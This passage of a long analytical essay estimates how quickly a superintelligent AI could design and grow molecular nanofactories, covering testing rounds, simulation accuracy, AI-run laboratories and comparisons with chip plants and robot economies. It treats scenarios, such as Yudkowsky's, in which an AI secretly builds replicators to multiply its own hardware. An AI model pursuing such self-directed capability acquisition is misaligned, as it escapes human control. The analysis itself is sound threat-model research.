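An AI could reduce the number of rounds of testing by choosing designs that still work when its predictions are somewhat wrong. Engineers do this when they build a bridge to carry several times the expected load. A seed only has to work well enough to build something better, so it doesn't need the best design, which might require precise knowledge of every force.

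CBN's redesigned tool is a small example. Shorter legs and a bond about 0.3 electronvolts stronger changed a result that had been close to even odds on bare silicon into one that came out the same way in all 163 attempts. Designers might avoid many failures by looking for large energy differences from the start, although suitable reactions may not exist for every step.

Wide margins matter because a complete machine depends on many predictions. If a design relies on *n* independent predictions and each is right with probability *p*, the chance that everything works the first time is *p*^*n*. With 100 predictions that are each 99% reliable, the chance is 37%. Raising the reliability to 99.9% raises the chance to 90%. But a machine that relied on 1,000 predictions of that reliability would have a 37% chance (own arithmetic).

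The AI could improve its odds by trying several designs at once. Ten designs that each have a 37% chance of working would give a 99% chance of at least one success if their failures were unrelated (own arithmetic). But they could all fail together if they relied on the same mistaken assumption about a surface.

A further possibility is that each round makes the next one faster. In Yudkowsky's story, the first crude machines matter mostly because they free the people from having to work through slow alien hands. If the first round takes *d* and each later one takes a fraction *q* of the time of the one before, then *R* rounds take

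*t*(design) = *d* × (1 − *q*^*R*) / (1 − *q*)

If the first round takes one month and each later round takes half as long as the one before, the total can never exceed two months, however many rounds there are. If each takes 90% as long, the limit is ten months (own arithmetic). This is a strong argument against multiplying today's experiment times by a large number of rounds, but it applies only if the early rounds produce better laboratory tools, not just better knowledge. CBN's experiments have produced a little of both, including more reliable tools, but the microscope still handles one operation at a time.

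### What parallel laboratories can shorten

Many laboratories working at once would greatly speed up a search through known alternatives. If each microscope tested one tool design a day, a thousand microscopes would test 10,000 designs in ten days, while a single microscope would take 27 years (own arithmetic). Parallel work also helps measure error rates, because the tests do not depend on one another.

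Running tests in parallel does not make any single test faster. If a surface takes a day to prepare, a thousand laboratories can prepare a thousand surfaces in a day, but none of them can prepare one in an hour. Steps that depend on each other must also still happen in order, so a team cannot test a gearbox before somebody has made the gears.

When later experiments depend only on information from earlier ones, an AI could prepare for every possible result. Suppose each experiment has *b* possible outcomes, and each outcome calls for a different next experiment. Running *k* rounds at the same time then takes

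(*b*^*k* − 1) / (*b* − 1) experiments

If each experiment has ten possible outcomes, covering four rounds at once takes 1,111 experiments and would reduce a hundred successive rounds to 25. If the AI could narrow the outcomes to two, 1,023 experiments would cover ten rounds at once and reduce the hundred rounds to ten (own arithmetic). Better prediction therefore makes parallel laboratories more valuable.

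A superintelligence might be very good at narrowing the outcomes in this way. But the method fails whenever an experiment needs a physical product of the previous one, which will be common in a project that uses each machine to build a better one. The AI would also need laboratories. If Kokotajlo is right that a specialised laboratory would take about a year to build, an AI that wanted to finish within weeks would have to use existing equipment.

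The protein route has an advantage here because suppliers already make many different molecules in parallel. Some advertised delivery of custom DNA within 72 hours as early as 2008. At that speed, an AI that needed the results of its first order before placing a second could fit only two orders into the week that Yudkowsky's scenario allows, so almost everything would have to work on the first or second attempt.

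### What simulation can replace

Simulation is the main way to replace rounds of physical testing with computation. Simulating chemistry means solving the Schrödinger equation, which describes how electrons behave around atomic nuclei. An exact solution is infeasible for all but the smallest systems because every electron affects every other. One unit of table salt, for example, has 28 electrons. A grid with ten points in each direction gives each electron 1,000 possible positions, so a full description of all 28 would contain 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (own arithmetic).

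Density functional theory, or DFT, avoids this by working with the electron density, which is the average number of electrons at each point in space. It writes the energy of the electrons as

*E*[*n*] = *T*[*n*] + *V*[*n*] + *J*[*n*] + *E*(xc)[*n*]

where *n* is the density. The terms stand for the energy of motion, the attraction to the nuclei, the ordinary electrical repulsion between electrons, and a correction for the remaining quantum effects. If anybody knew the exact form of the last term, the method would give the exact lowest energy. Nobody does, so chemists use approximations.

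A designer can repeat the calculation for different positions of the atoms to find which arrangements are stable and how much energy it takes to get from one to another. Freitas and Merkle used DFT for a three-year study of the reactions needed to build diamond, graphene and the tools themselves. According to the Lifeboat Foundation interview, they defined 53 reaction sequences with 252 steps and calculated 1,192 reaction energies. That averages about one energy a day over the three years. They typically checked three unwanted side reactions for each reaction.

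An AI with enough computers could probably repeat such a study in days, since most of the calculations can run at the same time. But Freitas and Merkle did the study before any laboratory had tested most of the reactions, and a faster study would still leave those tests to do.

The computing time for ordinary DFT grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, so doubling the size of the system makes the calculation take about eight times as long. The time for more accurate methods often grows faster. The table is based on assumed times, on a small supercomputer, of one minute for an ordinary calculation with 25 carbon atoms and 100 minutes for a more accurate one whose time grows with the fourth power of the number of electrons (own arithmetic).

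| Carbon atoms | Ordinary DFT | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 minute | 1.7 hours |
| 250 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 2,500 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |
| 70 million, as in Freitas's replicator | 42 trillion years | out of reach |

Designers would simulate only small parts of a replicator this way. Chemists can treat the few hundred atoms around a reaction in detail and use simpler mechanical models for stiff parts whose bonds do not change. Chip designers similarly study the physics of one transistor closely, then use a simple description of it in a circuit with billions of them. They can trust that description because they have measured enormous numbers of real transistors, but no such measurements would exist for the first molecular parts.

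### Where the errors matter

Common versions of DFT can get a reaction's energy barrier wrong by 0.1 to 0.4 electronvolts. At room temperature, an error of 0.1 electronvolts changes the predicted rate about 50-fold, and an error of 0.3 changes it about 100,000-fold. A side reaction with a predicted probability of 10⁻¹⁵ per placement might therefore have a true probability of 10⁻¹⁰. Even at a quarter of that true probability, adding one spare to every eight units in Phoenix's factory would no longer reduce failures (own arithmetic).

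An error of 0.3 electronvolts does not change the outcome if the wanted reaction has no barrier and every unwanted one has a barrier of several electronvolts. Simulation can therefore replace experiments much better for designs with wide margins than for designs that depend on a close competition between reactions.

The size of the error also depends on the property being calculated. For silicon, the simplest approximations give only about half the measured band gap, the range of energies that electrons cannot have. An AI would therefore need better methods to design electronic computers than to design structural beams. The simplest versions of DFT also omit much of the weak attraction between surfaces that are close together but not bonded. Molecular bearings depend on that attraction, so a designer has to add a correction for it.

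Simulations also leave out whatever the designer does not know about. A perfect calculation for a clean surface gives the wrong answer for a surface with an unnoticed impurity. More computing power would not fix this, although a careful AI could test how its design behaves with many possible impurities.

### What machine learning changes

A machine-learned force field is a model that predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms from examples, usually DFT results. Many such models add up a contribution from each atom:

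*E* ≈ Σ *e*(atom *i* and its neighbours)

Since each contribution depends mostly on nearby atoms, computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of atoms instead of its cube. In 2025, Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory released Open Molecules 2025, which contains more than 100 million DFT calculations for training such models, on structures of up to 350 atoms. The trained models can be about 10,000 times faster than DFT.

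A faster model would let a designer simulate the same reaction thousands of times with slightly different starting positions and see how often it failed. A simulation of moving atoms has to advance in steps of about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), so following a reaction for ten trillionths of a second takes 10,000 steps. At one minute per step, that would take a week, while a model 10,000 times faster would take about a minute (own arithmetic).

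But a model trained on DFT usually learns DFT's errors too, and it may add its own when atoms are arranged unlike those in its training examples. Deng and colleagues reported in 2025 that several general-purpose models systematically underestimated energies and forces in such cases, including surfaces and atoms partway through a move, both of which occur in mechanosynthesis. They also found that a small amount of extra data could correct much of the error, which suggests that a modest number of well-chosen calculations might correct much of it there too.

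Researchers are also working on DFT's underlying approximation. In 2025, a Microsoft team introduced Skala, a neural network trained on more accurate calculations to supply DFT's uncertain last term. For small molecules, its typical error in the energy needed to separate all the atoms was about 0.04 electronvolts. Similar accuracy for strained bonds on diamond and silicon would remove much of the uncertainty in reaction barriers, but the small-molecule results do not show that Skala would be that accurate for those bonds.

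Titotal expected in 2023 that machine learning would make calculations somewhat faster and let researchers study more materials, but that they would still need experiments. He may have underestimated the speedup, but his conclusion about experiments still seems right for a first machine, because someone has to check whether a new method is accurate for reactions that no laboratory has measured.

### AI in the laboratory

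AI systems already choose and run some physical experiments. At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a robotic system called the A-Lab mixed powders, heated them, analysed the products with X-rays and used the results to choose new recipes. Its developers reported in 2023 that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. It tried about 350 recipes, or roughly 20 a day (own arithmetic).

In 2024, Leeman and colleagues re-examined the A-Lab's results and concluded that it had not discovered any new materials. They argued that the automated analysis had misread many of the X-ray patterns, and that several supposedly new compounds were disordered versions of known ones. The robot did run experiments around the clock, but an AI that misreads its results may need more rounds of testing because it bases its next design on a mistake.

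Work with probe microscopes is closer to what a seed would need to do. Moriarty has suggested using machine learning to interpret their images, restore damaged tips and position atoms. In 2020, researchers in Germany trained a program that learned by trial and error to lift individual molecules from a surface, even though the tip could change without warning. A Finnish group reported in 2022 that a similar program had learned to move silver atoms and arranged 42 of them in a planned pattern. These programs do slow, skilled work that would otherwise need constant human attention. But sliding atoms across a surface is easier than building with them. In 2023, Moriarty told titotal that nobody had yet assembled even a simple three-dimensional structure with a scanning probe.

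AI can also help decide what to investigate. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse described Robin, a group of AI agents that proposed treatments for a common cause of blindness, planned experiments and analysed the data. People did the laboratory work. Over successive rounds, Robin identified ripasudil, a drug already used for another eye disease, as a promising candidate. The team went from the first idea to a finished paper in about two and a half months. That is fast for biology, but the cells still needed time to grow and respond, and further tests were needed to establish whether the drug works as a treatment.

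These projects are better evidence of how long each round would take than of how many rounds a superintelligence would need. Any AI would have to wait for a furnace to heat a sample or for cells to grow, unless it found a different experiment that answered the same question. The A-Lab's mistakes are poor evidence about the number of rounds because a superintelligence might not make similar ones. The successes don't establish that number either, because the researchers gave each system a well-defined task and equipment that already worked, and a superintelligence building the first nanofactory would have neither.

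### A design time for the reference case

To produce a working seed design within six weeks, an AI would have to finish in about 40 one-day rounds of testing and correction, or in more rounds if they were shorter. The necessary instruments and chemicals would have to be available at the start, since a single one-month delay would use up most of that time. Physics does not rule this out, but it would require very few surprises and very fast laboratories, and experience with mechanosynthesis so far gives little support for expecting either.

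As a less extreme comparison, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI that can accelerate research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. If "a few" means three, research would go about 33 times faster. Freitas's 16 years would shrink to six months, his pessimistic 32 years to a year, and titotal's 60 years to almost two years (own arithmetic). This speed-up is an average across technologies, however, and a field that depends heavily on new experiments could advance more slowly.

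To compress 16 years into one month, an AI would have to speed up the whole project 192-fold. If 5% of the original time were unavoidable waiting for experiments, the project would take almost ten months even if the AI's thinking took no time. At 30%, the project would take nearly five years (own arithmetic). Nobody knows the actual share, and better experiments could reduce it, but it would have to be very small for the design work to fit into a month.

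A design time of several months to a few years therefore seems a better working assumption than a few weeks. The earlier example of 90 one-day rounds and ten one-month rounds would take 390 days, or about 13 months. Growing from one kilogram to a million tonnes would then take only 15 days with a 12-hour doubling time (own arithmetic).

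## Comparing the route with robot factories and chip plants

While an AI spends months or years designing its first nanofactory, ordinary industry keeps making computers. Nanofactories speed up a takeoff only if they supply more hardware than other methods would have by the same date. The main alternatives are today's chip industry and a possible future economy in which robots build more robots and factories.

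### What chip plants already deliver

Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the world's stock of AI computing power had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. If the reference case's million tonnes of product were all racks, they would provide six times as much computing power as all the AI hardware sold by the end of 2025. If the trend holds, chip makers will have added that much by about August 2027 (own arithmetic). An AI that began designing a nanofactory in October 2026 would therefore have about ten months to finish the design, build the seed and complete all thirty doublings before chip makers caught up. However, chip makers sell to many customers, while a nanofactory's owner could keep everything it made.

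The seven-month figure is a poor guide to how fast chip plants can multiply. Worldwide capacity for making chips of all kinds has grown by only about 7% a year, a rate that doubles it in ten years. AI computing grew much faster because designs improved and manufacturers devoted a growing share of their best production lines to AI, a share that can't rise above 100%. New plants also take years to build. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and started volume production there at the end of 2024. Plants in Taiwan can take about half as long.

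Memory, equipment and power all limit expansion in 2026. Memory has been scarce since late 2025, when its makers moved production to the stacked chips that AI processors use. The most advanced processors also need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, and it sold just 44 in 2024. Power may set the firmest limit. If AI computing doubled every seven months and computing per watt stayed the same, its power demand would grow from 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to the world's entire present electricity supply by the end of 2029 (own arithmetic). More efficient chips would make this happen later.

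One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts by Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, thought chip production might hold back a wider industrial boom, perhaps by the fourth doubling, because the industry is complex and has long lead times. Binder, who had not studied the question in detail, replied that chip production takes up only a small part of the capital such an economy needs, so investors could make up for long lead times by building more plants at once. His reply is convincing for an economy that already has the right mix of industries, but the reader's worry seems more relevant to the first few years.

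### Three stages of an industrial explosion

*The industrial explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes how AI might speed up physical production in three stages. At first, AI systems direct human workers, which raises output about tenfold. Robots then replace the workers, and the robot factories take about a year to double. Finally, very small machines replicate in days or weeks. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a later podcast with Davidson and MacAskill, calls this stage atomically precise manufacturing. Nanofactories therefore come last here, whereas in Yudkowsky's scenario they come almost at once.

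The tenfold gain in the first stage looks high for better management alone. In the third part of his series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder cites US statistics showing that a plant near the top of its industry gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than an average one. He thinks AI could close only about a third of that gap. Running every plant around the clock would roughly double output. Together these changes would multiply output by about two and a half, so new technology and additional workers and equipment would have to supply the remaining factor of four (own arithmetic). Former office workers could fill many of the extra shifts, so a tenfold gain isn't absurd, but most of it depends on improvements nobody has yet specified.

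### Where the one-year doubling time comes from

The simplest estimate for the second stage uses the ratio of capital to output. If an economy owns capital worth *κ* years of output, reinvests a share *s* of that output and loses a fraction *δ* of its capital to wear each year, its capital grows at the rate

*g* = *s* / *κ* − *δ*

Rich countries have capital worth about three years of output. If they reinvested all their output and 5% of the capital wore out each year, the capital would grow 28% a year and double in 2.4 years (own arithmetic). But much of that capital is houses, shops and offices, which robots don't need.

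Binder does the calculation industry by industry in the first part of the series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He uses US government tables that record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, and looks for the mix of industries that grows fastest when

*x* = *A* × *x* + *D* × *x* + *g* × *B* × *x*

Here *x* lists the output of every industry. *A* gives the materials and services each industry uses up, *D* the replacements for its worn-out equipment, and *B* the equipment it needs for each unit of yearly output. With free labour and today's working hours, the highest possible growth rate is 0.61 a year, at which output doubles in 1.1 years. In the simple formula, that rate corresponds to capital worth only a year and a half of output (own arithmetic).

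The table shows how the doubling time changes as Binder adds costs and delays. The months come from his growth rates (own arithmetic).

| Included in the estimate | Plants staffed at all hours, with normal stoppages | Plants that never stop |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 months | 6 months |
| Cost of robots and computers | 11 months | 7 months |
| More expensive mining and energy | 12 months | 7 months |
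| Delays in delivery and construction | 14 months | 9 months |
| Some output goes to consumers | 26 months | 15 months |

Robots hardly affect the result. Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot replaces labour worth $30 an hour, so it pays for itself in six weeks. But making robots accounts for only 1.4% of output in his fastest-growing economy, while construction and machinery account for over a third, because a robot is of little use without a factory to work in.

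*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reaches similar doubling times with fewer inputs. MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that a $100,000 robot does the work of five people on $50,000 a year and costs $25,000 a year to run, so it earns back its price in under six months. They also imagine automated factories that take two years to build copies of themselves and use three-quarters of their capacity to do so, which gives a doubling time of about two and a half years. The robot estimate is weaker because it values robot labour at today's wages, which would fall as robots became common. The factory estimate depends mostly on construction time.

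None of these rates would apply at first, because the present economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools to grow that fast. In a shorter article, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double after AI can do all human cognitive work, and another two years to double again. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and replacing fossil fuels with solar and nuclear power at today's costs would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years. Jobs that only people can do might slow growth less than one would expect. If people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before more workers were needed, because people doing the other tasks could move to those jobs.

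### Machines that make their own weight in days

Estimates that consider only machinery give much shorter doubling times. Hanson argues in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* that factories can already double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, and that growth is slow because nobody can manufacture workers that quickly. If machines could replace almost all workers, he thinks the economy could plausibly double every month or so.

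Hanson also supports this figure with history. He estimates that the human economy doubled every 250,000 years under foraging, every thousand years under farming and every fifteen years under industry. If the next change shortened the doubling time by the same factor as either of the last two, it would fall to between three weeks and three months (own arithmetic). Two earlier changes are a very small sample, so the pattern adds little to the argument about workers.

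*Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (Shubov, 2021) reports that a 25-tonne machine for making steel pipe produces its own weight in two days, while machines for making nuts take 10 to 26 days. A piece of metal passes through about five machines before it becomes a finished product, so Shubov estimates 12 to 20 days for the whole sequence.

That is 20 to 35 times faster than Binder's 14 months (own arithmetic). The two results are compatible, because Shubov's figure leaves out the mine, the smelter, the power station and the building. Phoenix's copying time for his desktop factory similarly leaves out the power supply. Hanson's monthly doubling also seems too fast for a complete economy using present methods.

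Shubov's design doesn't achieve closure either. People would guide the factory, and its most complicated parts, including turbines, would come from Earth. He doubts that a lunar base could make solar cells, because they need semiconductor layers less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick. An AI that wants more computers would have even more difficulty, since processors need far finer work than solar cells. Robot factories on Earth can at least use purchased chips until they are able to make their own.

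An older lunar design assumes that each factory can make everything it needs. Freitas and Merkle describe how the engineer Georg von Tiesenhausen divided the factory into mining, parts production, assembly, storage, control and power. Power needs might reach gigawatts, so every factory would also have to build solar cells for its copies. In one growth plan, each factory makes three copies and then switches to useful products, because the site would otherwise run short of space and materials. That gives 40 factories after three generations, compared with 64 if all kept copying (own arithmetic).

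### How much faster robot factories could become

Davidson and Hadshar expect robot factories to improve with experience, so that their growth rate doubles after every one to five doublings of the robot stock. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of total production. At that rate, the price halves after about three doublings, which is in the middle of Davidson and Hadshar's range (own arithmetic).

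If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every *k* doublings, then *N* doublings take

*t* = (1 − *q*^*N*) / (1 − *q*) years, where *q* = 2^(−1/*k*)

The total never exceeds 2 years for *k* = 1 or 7.7 years for *k* = 5, however large *N* becomes (own arithmetic). Taken literally, the learning curve therefore implies infinite output within eight years, so something must stop the doubling time from falling. Ord thinks rounds of AI research will probably reach a similar minimum length.

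A learning curve for one product may also not apply to a whole economy. Binder calculated the highest possible growth rate for the US economy at several dates since 1947 and found that it had more than halved, even though output had doubled about three times. Companies had bought more and more equipment to save on labour. With cheap robot labour, they would want to use more labour to save on equipment, and he estimates that older methods, simpler buildings and less durable machines could reduce the doubling time to between four and eight months. A machine built to last 30 years makes little sense if the economy doubles every year, since it would be a negligible part of the capital stock for most of its life. The gain from switching to these methods would be substantial, but it could happen only once.

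Construction time becomes more important as growth speeds up. In Binder's simplest model, new capital starts producing only after a delay *τ*, and growth follows

*g* = *a* × e^(−*g* × *τ*)

where *a* is the growth rate without the delay. The table uses a delay of three months (own arithmetic).

| Productivity of capital | Doubling time without delay | Doubling time with delay |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly Binder's estimate (*a* = 0.8 a year) | 10 months | 12 months |
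| Ten times higher | 4.5 weeks | 11 weeks |
| A hundred times higher | 3 days | 4 weeks |

Robot factories could therefore double in days only if people or machines could also build and start up a new plant in days. Some delays are hard to avoid, because concrete has to set and a new chip plant needs time to reduce defects in its chips.

Animals show that complicated machinery can copy itself quickly, but the animals that reproduce quickly are small. By Freitas and Merkle's fourth-root rule, a one-milligram organism takes about a week to reproduce and a 100-kilogram one takes about 1.8 years (own arithmetic). The fruit fly is good evidence that machines of its size could double weekly, but for human-sized robots the same rule gives a result close to Binder's.

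Making machines smaller might close some of the gap. One of Binder's readers estimated the doubling time of a self-copying machine shop and found that most processes, except those using ovens and electric motors, run *N* times faster when everything is *N* times smaller. Shrinking the shop fivefold, running it around the clock and using less durable equipment would cut the doubling time to about five weeks. The smaller shop could make full-sized goods once it had grown large enough. This is one engineer's rough calculation, but it suggests that robot factories might approach the speed of nanofactories through gradual miniaturisation, without mechanosynthesis.

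### Biological robots

A middle route would use living cells instead of diamond machinery. An AI might design small, fast-growing organisms that later combine into larger bodies able to do industrial work. With enough food, one gram of these organisms doubling every two days would reach the million tonnes of the reference case in 80 days (own arithmetic). This route avoids the biggest doubt about nanofactories, because living things already copy themselves from ordinary chemicals.

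Turning a mass of flies into a useful worker would be difficult. Metamorphosis rebuilds one insect, and no known animal forms when millions of separate insects merge. The finished robot would also have to follow instructions and learn new jobs. An AI would need an extraordinary understanding of biology to design all this. Even then, the robots would not be computers, so they would have to build power stations and chip plants, which would bring back the construction delays.

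### When nanofactories would overtake robots

Suppose a robot economy starts with a million tonnes of automated machinery, the mass at which the reference case ends, and first doubles after one year. A nanotechnology programme begins on the same day and produces a working 1 kg seed after 1, 5 or 15 years. The robots' doubling time never falls below a month. The robot economy stops growing at 100 trillion tonnes, roughly a hundred times the mass of everything people have built. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that collecting the sunlight on less than 2% of the world's oceans or deserts would provide a hundred times today's energy, although with present solar designs this would take three times the copper in all known and suspected deposits.

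The table shows how long the nanofactories would take to outweigh the robot economy after the seed starts working. The shorter time in each cell is for a doubling time of 12 hours and the longer one is for four days (own arithmetic).

| Delay before the seed works | Robots double once a year | Robots' growth rate doubles every five doublings | Robots' growth rate doubles every doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
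| 1 year | 15 to 125 days | 15 to 125 days | 15 to 126 days |
| 5 years | 17 to 141 days | 19 to 155 days | robots have reached the limit |
| 15 years | 22 to 182 days | robots have reached the limit | robots have reached the limit |

In every case, the overtaking date depends mainly on the delay. Slowing the nanofactories from 12 hours to four days per doubling postpones that date by at most 160 days, but lengthening the delay from 1 to 15 years postpones it by more than 14 years or leaves nothing to overtake. The robots' starting mass also has little effect. If they began with a thousand times as much machinery, the nanofactories would need only ten more doublings, which take 5 to 40 days.

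Robots that improve with experience reach the limit after about 3.8 years on the fast learning curve and 7.8 years on the slow one. These times are probably too short, because the learning curve may not hold for a whole economy. But if robot factories came anywhere near these rates, a nanofactory arriving in 15 years would matter much less.

The table also assumes that nanofactories never run short of power. With a build energy of 100 MJ/kg and a fixed supply of 35 gigawatts, they could add only about 11 million tonnes a year. After a one-year delay, they would still overtake the robots in about three months. After a five-year delay, even robots that had not improved would weigh 32 million tonnes and add another 32 million the following year, so the nanofactories would never catch up unless they had more power (own arithmetic).

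Mass is a poor basis for comparing the routes, because a tonne of mining equipment does no computing and a nanofactory might make much better computers than today's. The delay still matters most when nanofactories are compared with the chip industry. At the present trend, the world's AI computing power would grow 3.3-fold during a one-year delay and nearly 400-fold during a five-year one. After five years, a million tonnes of today's racks would add less than 2% to the total (own arithmetic). Limits on electricity supply could well slow this growth before then, which would give nanofactories a larger advantage.

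Neither robot factories nor chip plants seem able to multiply an AI's hardware a thousandfold within weeks. Nanofactories might, but their speed would help an AI during a fast takeoff only if it already had a working seed or could get one almost immediately.

### Robots that build the laboratories

Robot factories might also bring nanofactories sooner, and Davidson and Hadshar expect robot factories to come first. Extra power would be a smaller benefit than earlier nanofactories. If Binder is right that electricity generation could quadruple in six years, 1% of the supply would rise to about 140 gigawatts, and the reference case would take 21 days instead of 45 (own arithmetic). Saving 24 days would not justify waiting six years.

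Adding laboratories would help more. Suppose a programme would take 15 years with a fixed number of laboratories, and robots double that number every year. If the rate of progress is proportional to the number of laboratories, the programme takes 3.5 years. If it is proportional only to the square root, because laboratories duplicate one another's work, the programme takes 5.3 years. A programme that would have taken one year still takes at least nine months (own arithmetic), so robots help most when the seed is many years away. More laboratories would not speed up experiments that have to be done one after another.
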